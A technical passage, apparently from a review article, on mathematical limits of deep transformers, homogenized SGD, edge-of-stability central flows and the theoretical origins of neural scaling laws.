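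Going from 10,000 tokens to a million raises the critical β tenfold in five dimensions but by only 15 per cent in 65 dimensions, while log n grows by half. Bruno and colleagues attribute the different rates to how the competing scores are arranged and see no conflict between the models. Similarly, the critical size of obstacles in a fluid was very different for spheres and rods.

### Noise from the MLP blocks

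Real transformers also contain blocks of neurons called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Koubbi and colleagues expect their argument to cover MLPs with random weights but don't prove it. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) proves such a limit for a model in which the attention weights are the same in every layer and only the MLP weights are random. The attention step is proportional to 1/L and the MLP step to 1/√L, so in the limit attention contributes the drift and the MLPs contribute the shared noise.

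For MLPs with m hidden neurons, the mean squared distance between the tokens and their limiting positions is at most a constant times

(log L)/L + 1/m

This is a stronger kind of result than the one for homogenized transformers because it tracks the tokens of an individual network, which is paired with a matching realization of the noise.

MLP noise can make tokens cluster even without attention. Agazzi and colleagues simulated 64 tokens in four dimensions passing through 2,000 layers with attention switched off. The tokens gathered into localized clusters with ReLU neurons and at two opposite points with tanh neurons. Negating the input of a tanh network without bias terms negates its output, so opposite tokens get opposite updates and stay opposite.

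Opposite points also appear when the noise comes from attention. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, made only the matrices V random and fixed the scores at xᵢ·xⱼ. They proved that two tokens always end up either together or opposite each other, and that the second outcome is possible only if

cosh(2β) > d − 2

For d = 10, this means β above about 1.38. In simulations with 40,000 runs for each setting, opposite pairs began to appear close to the predicted values. Random weights can therefore produce opposite pairs as well as collapse to a single point.

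### After training

The assumption that a transformer's weights are independent is exact only before training, because training correlates the weights of different layers, as Koubbi and colleagues acknowledge. Their law describes how signals pass through an untrained network. This is useful for choosing starting weights and step sizes, but the law may not describe the network after training.

Trained language models depart from the logistic law, under which similarity can only rise with depth. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes representations that compress strongly in the middle layers and then recover. It measures compression by an entropy that is low when a few directions dominate the token representations. In the ordinary language model that *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) uses as a baseline, this entropy falls almost to zero in the middle layers.

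Entropy and average similarity are different quantities, however. Some trained models have residual stream entries thousands of times larger than usual, and one very long token vector can dominate the entropy even if the others point in many directions. A model that rescales every token vector to length 1 excludes this possibility.

Koubbi and colleagues nevertheless suggest that transformers with the same weights in every layer are a "principled approximation" to trained ones. Their theorem supports the narrower claim that, in the ballistic regime, a deep network with independent layers behaves like one that applies the average head b in every layer. If the network instead repeated one randomly chosen layer, the remainder ξ would push in a similar direction each time and add up roughly in proportion to L instead of √L. Sharing weights would therefore change the law whenever noise matters,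 as it does with the usual starting weights.

Experiments with image models support the suggestion more strongly than the theorem does. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that the layers of trained models fall into a few consecutive phases with similar representations. It also describes compact copies trained to repeat one block within each phase. For the image model DINOv2, a copy with two distinct blocks recovered 96 per cent of the original's accuracy, measured with a simple classifier on top, and one with three recovered 98 per cent. Such a network resembles a rock with a few thick beds more than a uniform rock. The copies learned their weights by training, not by averaging those of the original.

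*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) reused a single block at every depth. Wide versions were nearly as accurate as standard models on the ImageNet-1K photographs. But these networks shared their weights from the start of training, so the result shows that a network with shared weights can do the task, not that shared weights approximate what separate layers learn.

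Fedorov and colleagues trained image classifiers with 128 attention layers on CIFAR-10. Those that started with the same V in every layer were less accurate than those that started with independent random ones. The shared V was the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sharing V from the effect of using the identity.

### Deep limits that include training

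A limit for trained transformers has to describe the weights as well as the tokens. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (Gibson and Reisinger, 2026) derives such a limit for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay that is standard for language models. The transformer has only attention layers, without masking or normalization, and its weights are initially independent. Each layer averages over its heads and updates the tokens by a step proportional to 1/L, as in the ballistic regime.

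The macrostate is the distribution of head weights at each depth, much like the distribution of neurons in a wide layer. Training moves every head according to its own weights and to averages over the tokens and the other heads. The heads do become dependent on one another, but only through these averages, which become predictable in a large network. For a fixed number of training steps, the typical error in the token positions, and in the gradients passed back through the layers, is at most a constant times

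1/L + 1/(L^(1/3) √H)

With 64 layers and 64 heads, this expression is about 0.05. The constant is unknown and can grow with the number of training steps, but not with the number of tokens. The bound holds for all inputs up to a given size, including ones that weren't in the training data. Weight decay is essential to the proof because it keeps the weights in the same bounded region at every step.

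This result extends beyond the independent weights of homogenized transformers and shows how drift can arise. If the starting weights have mean zero, the average head output is zero, so the infinite network initially leaves every token in place. The first training steps correlate the matrices within each head, so their product no longer averages to zero and the tokens begin to drift.

In *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) show that, in a similar limit, training by gradient flow reaches a global minimum of the loss if the initial loss is small enough and the neural tangent kernel of the attention layers meets a positivity condition. Requiring a small initial loss is a strong assumption, because it means the network must already be close to a solution.

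Neither result covers training in the diffusive regime, where steps are of size 1/√L and the noise does not average out. According to Gibson and Reisinger, the obstacle is that the usual theory of stochastic equations requires each quantity at a given depth to depend only on the noise up to that depth. But gradients are computed backwards from the last layer, so the gradient at a given depth depends on the random weights of all later layers.

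## Averaging over training steps

The limits so far average over neurons, layers or attention heads. Training also has a fine scale in time, the single step, and averaging over many steps could give a macroscopic law. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), successive steps differ because each uses a randomly drawn part of the data. When every step uses all the data, nothing is random, but steps can still differ because the weights can jump back and forth.

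### A stochastic equation for SGD

The clearest results for random steps concern a linear model with squared error. Example i consists of a list aᵢ of d inputs and a target yᵢ. The model predicts w·aᵢ, so its error is rᵢ = w·aᵢ − yᵢ, and the loss on n examples is

L(w) = ½(r₁² + … + rₙ²)

SGD draws one example at random, changes the weights by −ηrᵢaᵢ, and repeats. Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, compare this process with a stochastic differential equation that they call homogenized SGD:

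dW = −η∇L(W) dt + η√((2/n) L(W) H) dB

One unit of time is n steps, so each step lasts 1/n, which is the scale ratio. The first term is the average effect of the steps. In the second, dB is Gaussian noise and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. For a linear model, H = Σaᵢaᵢᵀ, which depends only on the inputs.

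Apart from a small correction, the random steps in one unit of time have the covariance η²Σrᵢ²aᵢaᵢᵀ. Homogenized SGD gets its noise term by replacing each rᵢ² with the average over all examples, 2L/n. This replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which gave the wrong conductivity for the layered wall. Here the replacement is safe if the size of the error on an example is almost unrelated to the direction of its inputs.

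The conditions on the data ensure this. Both n and d must be large, and neither may exceed a fixed power of the other. Each eigenvector of the matrix of dot products between examples must be spread over many examples, and the targets must not line up too closely with any of these eigenvectors. The starting weights must be similarly unrelated to the data, though they may be zero, and the learning rate may change only gradually. Linear regression with Gaussian inputs meets these conditions under mild assumptions on their covariance.

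Under these conditions, Paquette and colleagues prove that SGD and homogenized SGD give nearly the same values for quadratic functions of the weights, such as the training loss, the expected squared error on new data and the distance from the correct weights. Over any fixed number of time units, the difference is at most d^(−c) for some positive c, with a probability that approaches 1 faster than any power of d. The learning rate doesn't have to shrink, whereas older stochastic equations for SGD are accurate only in the limit of a small learning rate, where the noise also disappears.

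### An equation for the loss

In high dimensions these quadratic functions also become predictable, although each run draws its examples at random. With a constant learning rate, the training loss Ψ(t) follows

Ψ(t) = G(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − s) Ψ(s) ds

K(t) = (η²/n) Σⱼ λⱼ² e^(−2ηλⱼt)

Here G(t) is the loss that gradient flow would have at time t, and the λ's are the eigenvalues of H. The integral adds up the effects of all earlier noise. The noise at time s is proportional to the loss Ψ(s), because larger errors cause larger steps. One factor of λⱼ accounts for the strength of the noise in direction j, and the other for how much a displacement in that direction raises the loss. The exponential describes how later steps remove the displacement.

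This equation has memory, like the one for the pressure in the cracks of fractured rock. The next loss depends on both the current loss and which directions still contain noise from earlier steps.

A small case shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose n = d and each example has a single nonzero input, equal to 1 and different for every example. All the λ's are then 1, and the solution is

Ψ(t) = Ψ(0) e^(−(2η − η²)t)

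With η = 1, the loss after n steps is 37 per cent of its initial value, whereas gradient flow would give 14 per cent. We can check the 37 per cent directly, because one step at η = 1 fits the drawn example perfectly. After n random draws, 1/e of the examples, or 37 per cent, have never been drawn, and they account for all the remaining loss.

The individual weights differ between the two processes. In SGD, 63 per cent of them are now exactly right and the rest haven't moved. In homogenized SGD, every weight has moved part of the way to its correct value and carries some Gaussian noise. Paquette and colleagues expect that, in general, the two processes match only in low-dimensional statistics.

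The integral of the kernel K over all times is the total loss that one unit of present loss will create through noise. It equals η/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by n. If it exceeds 1, each unit of loss creates more than one unit of new loss, and training becomes unstable. When every input vector has length 1, the eigenvalues add up to n, so the limit is η = 2 whatever the individual eigenvalues are.

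In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) use the same equations to show that the noise doesn't help a least-squares model do well on new data. The gradient is a linear function of the weights, so the average of the weights over many runs follows gradient flow exactly, and scatter around that average can only raise the error, which is convex. The researchers stress that noise might still help in non-convex problems such as training a neural network.

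The prediction can work on real data that don't meet the conditions exactly. Paquette and colleagues passed 4,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection through 2,000 fixed random ReLU neurons and trained a linear model on the outputs. At several learning rates, the predicted training loss and test error matched those of a single run of SGD. But only the last layer learned, so this experiment isn't evidence about networks whose hidden neurons change.

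### Beyond least squares

*Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues, 2023) extends homogenized SGD to multi-index models, in which the loss is a nonlinear function of a few weighted sums of the inputs. These include logistic regression and small student–teacher networks. The inputs must be Gaussian but may be correlated. SGD must use each example only once, whereas the least-squares theorem allows it to reuse data.

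The macrostate is a set of overlaps for each eigenvalue of the input covariance. When the inputs are independent with equal variances, the sets merge into one and the equations become those of Saad and Solla. The stability limit again depends on the average eigenvalue instead of the largest. In a test on logistic regression with 1,000 inputs, Collins-Woodfin and colleagues varied the largest eigenvalue while keeping the average at 1. SGD stopped approaching the correct weights at a learning rate of about 12 in every case.

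In both of these settings, the prediction depends on the data only through linear combinations of the trained weights. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, May 2026) removed this restriction for one simple model. A diagonal linear network multiplies input i by uᵢvᵢ and adds up the results, so it contains one copy of the earlier two-weight network for each input. Its output is still linear in the inputs, but the curvature of its loss changes during training.

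They prove that SGD, homogenized SGD and a deterministic equation agree on the error and on the average curvature to within a constant times d^(−c), for any c below ½. The deterministic equation is more complicated than before, because differentiating one average produces products of new ones, and a finite list of averages no longer gives a closed system of equations. They instead track a function of several variables, which obeys a partial integro-differential equation.

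This closure requires fresh Gaussian examples with uncorrelated inputs, because correlated inputs produce products that the chosen function doesn't contain. In simulations with correlated inputs, the error still approached a predictable curve as d grew, so the restriction may come from the proof technique. The theorem also assumes that the weights stay bounded, which García Malaxechebarría and colleagues verify only in a special case with a small learning rate.

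Homogenized SGD has the same form as an equation derived for small steps, after a change of time scale, but it predicted the final error better at large learning rates. In some simulations with large steps, the error rose sharply while the curvature dropped. Ordinary networks behave similarly even without random noise.

### The edge of stability

Consider full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses all the data, on the loss L(x) = ½Sx² with constant curvature S. The gradient is Sx, so each step gives

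xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηS)xₜ

The weight x approaches zero only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so S must be below 2/η. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. If S is 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x changes sign every time but shrinks. If S is 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as large as at the start.

In a network, the same calculation applies approximately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, matters most. Training should fail if the sharpness rises above 2/η. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that the sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and then stays close to that value while training continues, a regime they named the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues list it with the neural scaling laws among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, so it too began as a phenomenological law.

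*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian et al., 2024) describes a typical run in which an image transformer was trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the sharpest direction by growing amounts, and the loss rose. But the sharpness soon fell below 200, the jumps died down, and the cycle started again. A second eigenvalue reached the threshold at about step 3,600.

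Alex Damian and colleagues explained the sudden fall in 2023. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction and x the current displacement along it. Expanding the gradient around w̄ gives

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The second term drives the oscillation, as in the quadratic example. The third exists because the sharpness S varies from place to place. The weights move as if bouncing between the walls of a valley. At a fixed distance from the valley floor, the loss is higher where the valley is narrower, so each step down the gradient also moves the weights towards a wider part. This effect grows with x², so a large oscillation lowers the sharpness, which ends the oscillation.

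### A smooth path through the oscillation

The central flow of Cohen and colleagues describes the average position of the weights instead of each jump. Averaged over many steps, x is zero but x² is not. If σ² is the average of x², then the average position obeys

dw/dt = −η(∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w))

The first term is ordinary gradient flow. The second pushes the parameters towards lower curvature, and it remains even though the averaged equation no longer describes the oscillation.

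We still need σ². Cohen and colleagues determine it by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η once it gets there. When gradient flow alone would raise the sharpness, only one value of σ² exactly cancels the rise:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/|∇S|²

Otherwise σ² is zero and the central flow reduces to gradient flow. When several eigenvalues reach the threshold, similar conditions determine a matrix that replaces σ².

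An artificial loss shows what the formula means:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − cy

where c is a small positive constant. Near x = 0 the sharpness is y, and each step changes y by η(c − ½x²). While x is small, y rises steadily. Above 2/η, x oscillates with growing size until ½x² exceeds c, and y falls again. Since y returns to the same value after each cycle, x² must average 2c, which is also what the formula gives. For η = 0.3 and c = 0.01, the threshold is 6.67 and the typical size of x is 0.14.

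The derivation of Darcy's law got its unknown microscopic term from the cell problem, whereas the central flow gets it by requiring S to stay at 2/η, a closure assumption taken from experiments. The central flow therefore doesn't independently derive this behavior of S. It also takes the initial rise in sharpness as given, and Cohen and colleagues say this rise is still unexplained. It does predict the path of the weights, the size of the oscillation and the loss curve, without any fitted constants.

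### How well central flows match real networks

Cohen and colleagues tested these predictions on six architectures. A convolutional network, a ResNet and an image transformer classified part of CIFAR-10, while an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model learned to sort sequences. The researchers trained each network with squared error and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, using three optimizers: gradient descent, RMSProp and a simplified RMSProp with one step size for all weights. RMSProp adjusts each weight's step size according to the size of its recent gradients and is equivalent to Adam without momentum.

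In most of these runs, the real weights stayed close to the central flow, while ordinary gradient flow (or its counterpart for RMSProp) moved far away from them. In the image transformer, three eigenvalues eventually reached the threshold, and the central flow predicted the average squared oscillation along each of the three directions. It also predicted the smoothed training loss, which is higher than the loss at the centre of the valley. With one oscillating direction, the gap between these two losses is σ²/η. The loss along the central flow never rises, so it measures progress better than the raw loss, which goes up and down.

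In the simplified flow for RMSProp, the oscillation keeps the actual step size at 2/S, the largest stable value, whatever the learning rate. The learning rate affects only the strength of the force towards lower curvature. When Cohen and colleagues removed this force from the equations, the loss fell faster at first but more slowly in the long run, because the weights entered sharper regions where only small steps were stable.

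The approximation gets worse as the learning rate increases and after very large spikes in the gradient. It gets worse more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. It also gets worse when ReLU replaces the smooth function GELU, whereas the exact macrostate of 15 averages relied on the straight pieces of ReLU. Following a central flow takes much more computation than training, so Cohen and colleagues used only small networks. They expect the results to carry over to larger ones, since the edge of stability occurs there too.

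### Three time scales

The usual limit of small learning rates can't justify the central flow, because 2/η then becomes so large that the sharpness never reaches it. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) instead proposes a limit of small ε for the loss g + εh, where g forms a steep valley and εh pulls the weights along the valley floor. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the cycles of rising and falling sharpness take about 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor takes about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these times are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps.

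Berthier treats the three times as independent variables, much as the two-scale expansion treated the positions x and y, and expands the weights in powers of √ε. The leading term is the central flow, and the oscillations appear in the next term. The central flow therefore fits the definition of homogenization, but only formally. The method neither proves convergence nor bounds the error, so Berthier calls the results "conjectures with strong supporting evidence".

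The derivation also assumes that the sharpness along the limiting path never exceeds 2/η, but artificial examples can violate this assumption. With the loss ½yx² − cy, x can shrink to almost zero while y is still low, and then take so long to grow back that y rises well past 2/η. Berthier's example includes an extra term that keeps pushing x away from zero.

Other models average over the jumps but keep the slower cycles. *Rod Flow* (2026) follows the midpoint between two successive steps and the displacement between them, and *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the oscillation its own differential equation. Both therefore need an extra variable, as the model of fractured rock does. With this variable, *Edge Flow* reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots 2/η and then settles. When several eigenvalues are at the edge, the real sharpness settles slightly above 2/η. *Edge Flow* shows a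 smaller excess, while the central flow allows none. The discrepancy seems to have little effect on the loss.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both kinds of model from a single function of two sets of weights:

L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

Setting its derivatives to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w) and w = w′ − η∇L(w′). The solutions are the points where gradient descent stops and the pairs of points it alternates between forever. Regis and Chewi show that the central flow is the rod flow averaged over the slower cycles. They also derive central flows for optimizers with momentum, including Adam and AdamW, which the original theory didn't cover. In their experiments on neural networks, these flows followed the real weights before and after training reached the edge of stability.

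### Random noise and self-generated oscillation

We can prove a theorem about homogenized SGD because its noise comes from a known source. SGD is equally likely to draw each example, so we can calculate the noise from the current errors and the inputs, and in high dimensions its effects on the loss average out. At the edge of stability, the oscillation comes from the weights' own dynamics and changes the curvature that controls it. With several unstable directions, the motion is often chaotic. We don't know a distribution from which to calculate σ², so we have to infer it from the observed balance at 2/η and rely on experiments to support the argument.

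The theorem covers only models much simpler than the networks in those experiments. The curvature never changes in least squares, so homogenized SGD can't produce an edge of stability there. The central flow applies to real architectures, but only when every step uses all the data, whereas engineers normally train on small random batches. Random batches also push networks towards lower curvature more strongly than full-batch training does.

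Cohen and colleagues don't know whether SGD on a network oscillates around any deterministic path through weight space. They suggest that an equation might instead predict only the loss or the network's outputs. Homogenized SGD already does this for least squares, matching the loss of SGD but not its weights.

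## Where the power laws of language models come from

The limits discussed so far describe how a single network changes from layer to layer or from one training step to the next. A neural scaling law describes how the final loss varies across many separately trained networks, so it needs a different kind of derivation. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among ten open directions for deep learning theory.

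Researchers have tried to explain these power laws in two main ways. One is to measure the structure of the training text and calculate the exponent from it. The other is to add up many unequal parts, such as skills or problems, none of which follows a power law by itself.

Forecasts depend mainly on the exponent. If the exponent for data is 0.2, ten times as much text removes 37 per cent of the reducible loss, which is the part of the loss above its floor. If the exponent is 0.4, the same increase removes 60 per cent.

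### An exponent computed from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues derive the exponent for D, the number of tokens in the training text. They consider networks large enough, and trained well enough, that only D limits their performance.

The derivation starts with how strongly a token depends on the token n places earlier. For any two tokens μ and ν, let

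C(n) = P(μ, with ν n places later) − P(μ) P(ν)

This is zero if the two tokens occur independently. In children's stories, which often begin with "Once upon a time", it is positive for "Once" and "time" at n = 3. The values for all pairs of tokens form a matrix, and its largest singular value (the most it can stretch a vector of length 1) measures the strongest correlation at distance n. In real text, this singular value falls roughly as n^(−β).

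A network can learn such a dependence only if the training text reveals it. Frequencies estimated from D tokens have random errors of about 1/√D, so the correlation at distance n stands out from the noise only when n^(−β) is larger than about 1/√D. The longest usable distance, which Cagnetta and colleagues call the prediction horizon, is therefore

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

We also need to know how much a longer context helps. Let Hₙ be the average uncertainty about the next token when the previous n tokens are known. No model that sees only n tokens can have a lower loss than this. As n grows, Hₙ approaches a final value H∞, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it does so as a power law:

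Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

Now suppose that a network trained on D tokens makes nearly perfect use of the last n* tokens and gains nothing from earlier ones. Its loss is then about Hₙ at n = n*, and combining the two relations gives

L(D) − H∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each.

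| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, all datasets fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text makes the horizon 3.7 times as long and cuts the reducible loss by about 35 per cent. The observed exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a decline when the horizon approaches the longest context the network can use.

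They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens. They couldn't get γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length. Instead, they took the network trained on the most text and measured its loss at each context length, keeping only the short lengths at which more training text had stopped lowering the loss. This left 16 lengths for TinyStories but only three for WikiText. Other architectures gave consistent values of γ, so it appears to be a property of the text, even though measuring it takes a trained network.

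The theory also makes a prediction that tests γ and β separately. Let Lₙ be the loss on tokens with exactly n tokens of context. When Lₙ is plotted against D, the curves for different n lie far apart. When n^γ Lₙ is plotted against D/n^(2β), they should fall on one curve, and for most of the networks they did. The exception was a LLaMA-style transformer trained on TinyStories, whose curves came together best when β was about 0.65. That value would give a loss exponent of 0.25, but its loss still followed the originally predicted exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

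### What the calculation assumes about the network

This derivation represents the network only by the assumption that it learns quickly within the horizon, without modeling layers or weights. If the loss from making poor use of nearby tokens shrinks like D^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β), so a network that learned slowly enough to make δ the smaller would have exponent δ.

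Cagnetta and colleagues tested the assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens. For each context length, they considered only networks trained on at least ten times the text needed to detect correlations at that distance. In every case, the loss approached its floor faster than D^(−0.185). They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for kernel methods, which would include networks with a frozen neural tangent kernel.

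The tests cover a small range of horizons, reaching only a few tens of tokens even with the largest datasets. Current language models accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take 1.6 million times as much text if β stayed at 0.88, but β may change. In WikiText, the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so the loss exponent should change once the horizon passes that distance.

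This calculation resembles computing permeability from a scan of a rock. In both cases, measurements of fine structure determine a number in the macroscopic law without fitting to that law. For the rock, the Stokes equations give the form of the law and the pores give its coefficient. Here the measured structure is in the data, not in the network, and it gives the exponent. The coefficient remains unknown because the derivation keeps track only of proportions. In this respect the derivation is closer to Mei's estimate of the forces in a pore, which gave the form of Darcy's law but not the permeability.

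### Adding up skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead of distances. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given quantum or not. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the i-th most common one is needed with probability

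pᵢ ∝ i^(−(α+1))

for some positive α. In the simplest version, each token needs only one quantum, and lacking it always costs the same. The reducible loss of a network that has learned the first r quanta is then proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

pᵣ₊₁ + pᵣ₊₂ + … ∝ r^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, r is proportional to the size N of the network, and the reducible loss falls like N^(−α). For data, suppose that a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. The last quantum it learns then satisfies D pᵣ = τ, which makes r proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The exponent for data is therefore α/(α+1), which is smaller than α, the exponent for parameters.

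This sum differs from the averages in homogenization, where a large enough block of sand can represent the rest. The quanta a network has learned aren't a representative sample, because the ones it lacks are all rarer.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks with α = 0.4. For each subtask, the network had to decide whether an odd number of three particular bits, out of 100, were 1. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The exponent for training steps was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. One reason is that the time to learn a subtask grew like p^(−0.81) instead of 1/p, though this alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports more generally that the quanta model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the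 one for training steps.

Nobody has a list of the quanta for real text. Michaud and colleagues looked for them in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those for which the gradient of the loss pointed in similar directions. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the sizes of the groups, plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, should fall with a slope of −1.08, but the measured slope was −1.24.

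Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of this slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory, but that uncertainty is more than twice the value of α they were trying to confirm. On the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1.

They also say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. The loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This could mean that most tokens need several quanta, or that learning is gradual and there are no quanta.

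### Repeated attempts at a problem

A similar sum explains a power law unrelated to training. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had language models attempt each problem in a set k times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. They found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of k. When most problems have been solved, this quantity nearly equals the average failure rate.

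Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is surprising. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability

(1 − p)^k

The probability that every attempt at a problem fails decreases exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.1 probability of success, the probability that all fail is 0.5 per cent after 50 attempts and 0.003 per cent after 100. Schaeffer and colleagues found this exponential decrease on each of the 128 mathematics problems they checked, which Pythia models had attempted.

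The power law comes from averaging over problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

This is 10 per cent after 9 attempts and 1 per cent after 99. After k attempts, the remaining failures come mostly from problems with p below about 1/k, and about 1/k of all problems are that hard.

Other distributions give other exponents. If the density of success rates near zero is Cp^(b−1), the average failure rate for large k is approximately

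C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in k implies a density of this form. The Pythia data fitted such distributions, and the exponents calculated from them agreed closely with those of the measured curves.

Since the attempts are independent, this agreement follows mathematically from the distribution of p. In practice, the distribution is useful for estimating the exponent. On artificial data with a known exponent, fitting the distribution gave a relative error about ten times smaller than fitting a line to the curve.

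The power law can't continue forever on a fixed set of problems. Once k is much larger than 1/p for the hardest problem, the failure rate falls exponentially again. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the failure rate levels off instead.

These derivations obtain one power law from another. Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain why the difficulty of the problems has this distribution, and the quanta hypothesis assumes that the frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a percolation model of the data. Percolation theory studies how randomly chosen sites connect, like the open cells in the earlier test of permeability. The quanta model is a limiting case of the percolation model, although the percolation model suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and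 in parallel.

### Too many features for the available dimensions

In the quanta model, the reducible loss comes from what the network hasn't learned. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) considers a network that stores everything, but imprecisely. Its model compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then approximately reconstructs the list. Each feature has its own vector in m dimensions, and the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−s).

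At most m vectors can be at right angles to one another. The network can represent the m most common features with such vectors and drop the rest. The loss is then the total frequency of the dropped features, as with quanta, and for s above 1 it falls as m^(−(s−1)). In this case, called weak superposition, the exponent depends on the data.

In strong superposition, every feature has a vector with m components, and the vectors overlap. When one feature is present, the network also detects a false trace of each of the others, with a strength equal to the dot product of the two vectors. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and random directions. The squares of a vector's components add up to 1, so each averages 1/m, and so does the squared overlap of two vectors. Training can arrange the vectors better than chance, but if there are many more than m of them, the largest squared overlap can't be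 much below 1/m. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/m and depends little on how common each feature is.

Liu and colleagues switched between the two cases by changing the weight decay. With strong superposition, the exponent stayed close to 1 even when the frequencies didn't follow a power law. It rose only when the frequencies were very unequal, to about 2(s − 1) for s above 1.5. They observed this rule in their experiments but haven't fully derived it.

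In language models, m corresponds to the width of the residual stream. Liu and colleagues examined four families of models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. As m grew, the squared overlaps between the vectors for different output tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and the loss fell as a power of m with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. But larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, so the exponent doesn't measure the effect of width alone.

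The data can still influence the loss when a model's width is limited. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, study a model that predicts each token from the previous one, using fixed random vectors of limited width. Token frequencies follow a power law, known for words as Zipf's law, and the derived loss depends on that law's exponent. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on WikiText2 and a collection of web pages.

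### Data without power laws

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether power-law scaling requires a power law in the data. They joined about 8,000 points with about 50,000 random links and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing each link with equal probability. Neither the points nor the steps have power-law frequencies. Two-layer transformers learned to predict the next point, and their reducible loss still fell as a power law, with exponents of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. For data, the power-law fits had about 1/24 the squared error of exponential fits.

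Even the simplest way to learn a random walk, counting how often each step occurs, gives a power law in D. The random errors in the counted frequencies are about 1/√D, and the extra loss is proportional to their squares, so for ordinary data of this kind it falls like 1/D. We therefore have to explain why the transformers improved more slowly than counting would.

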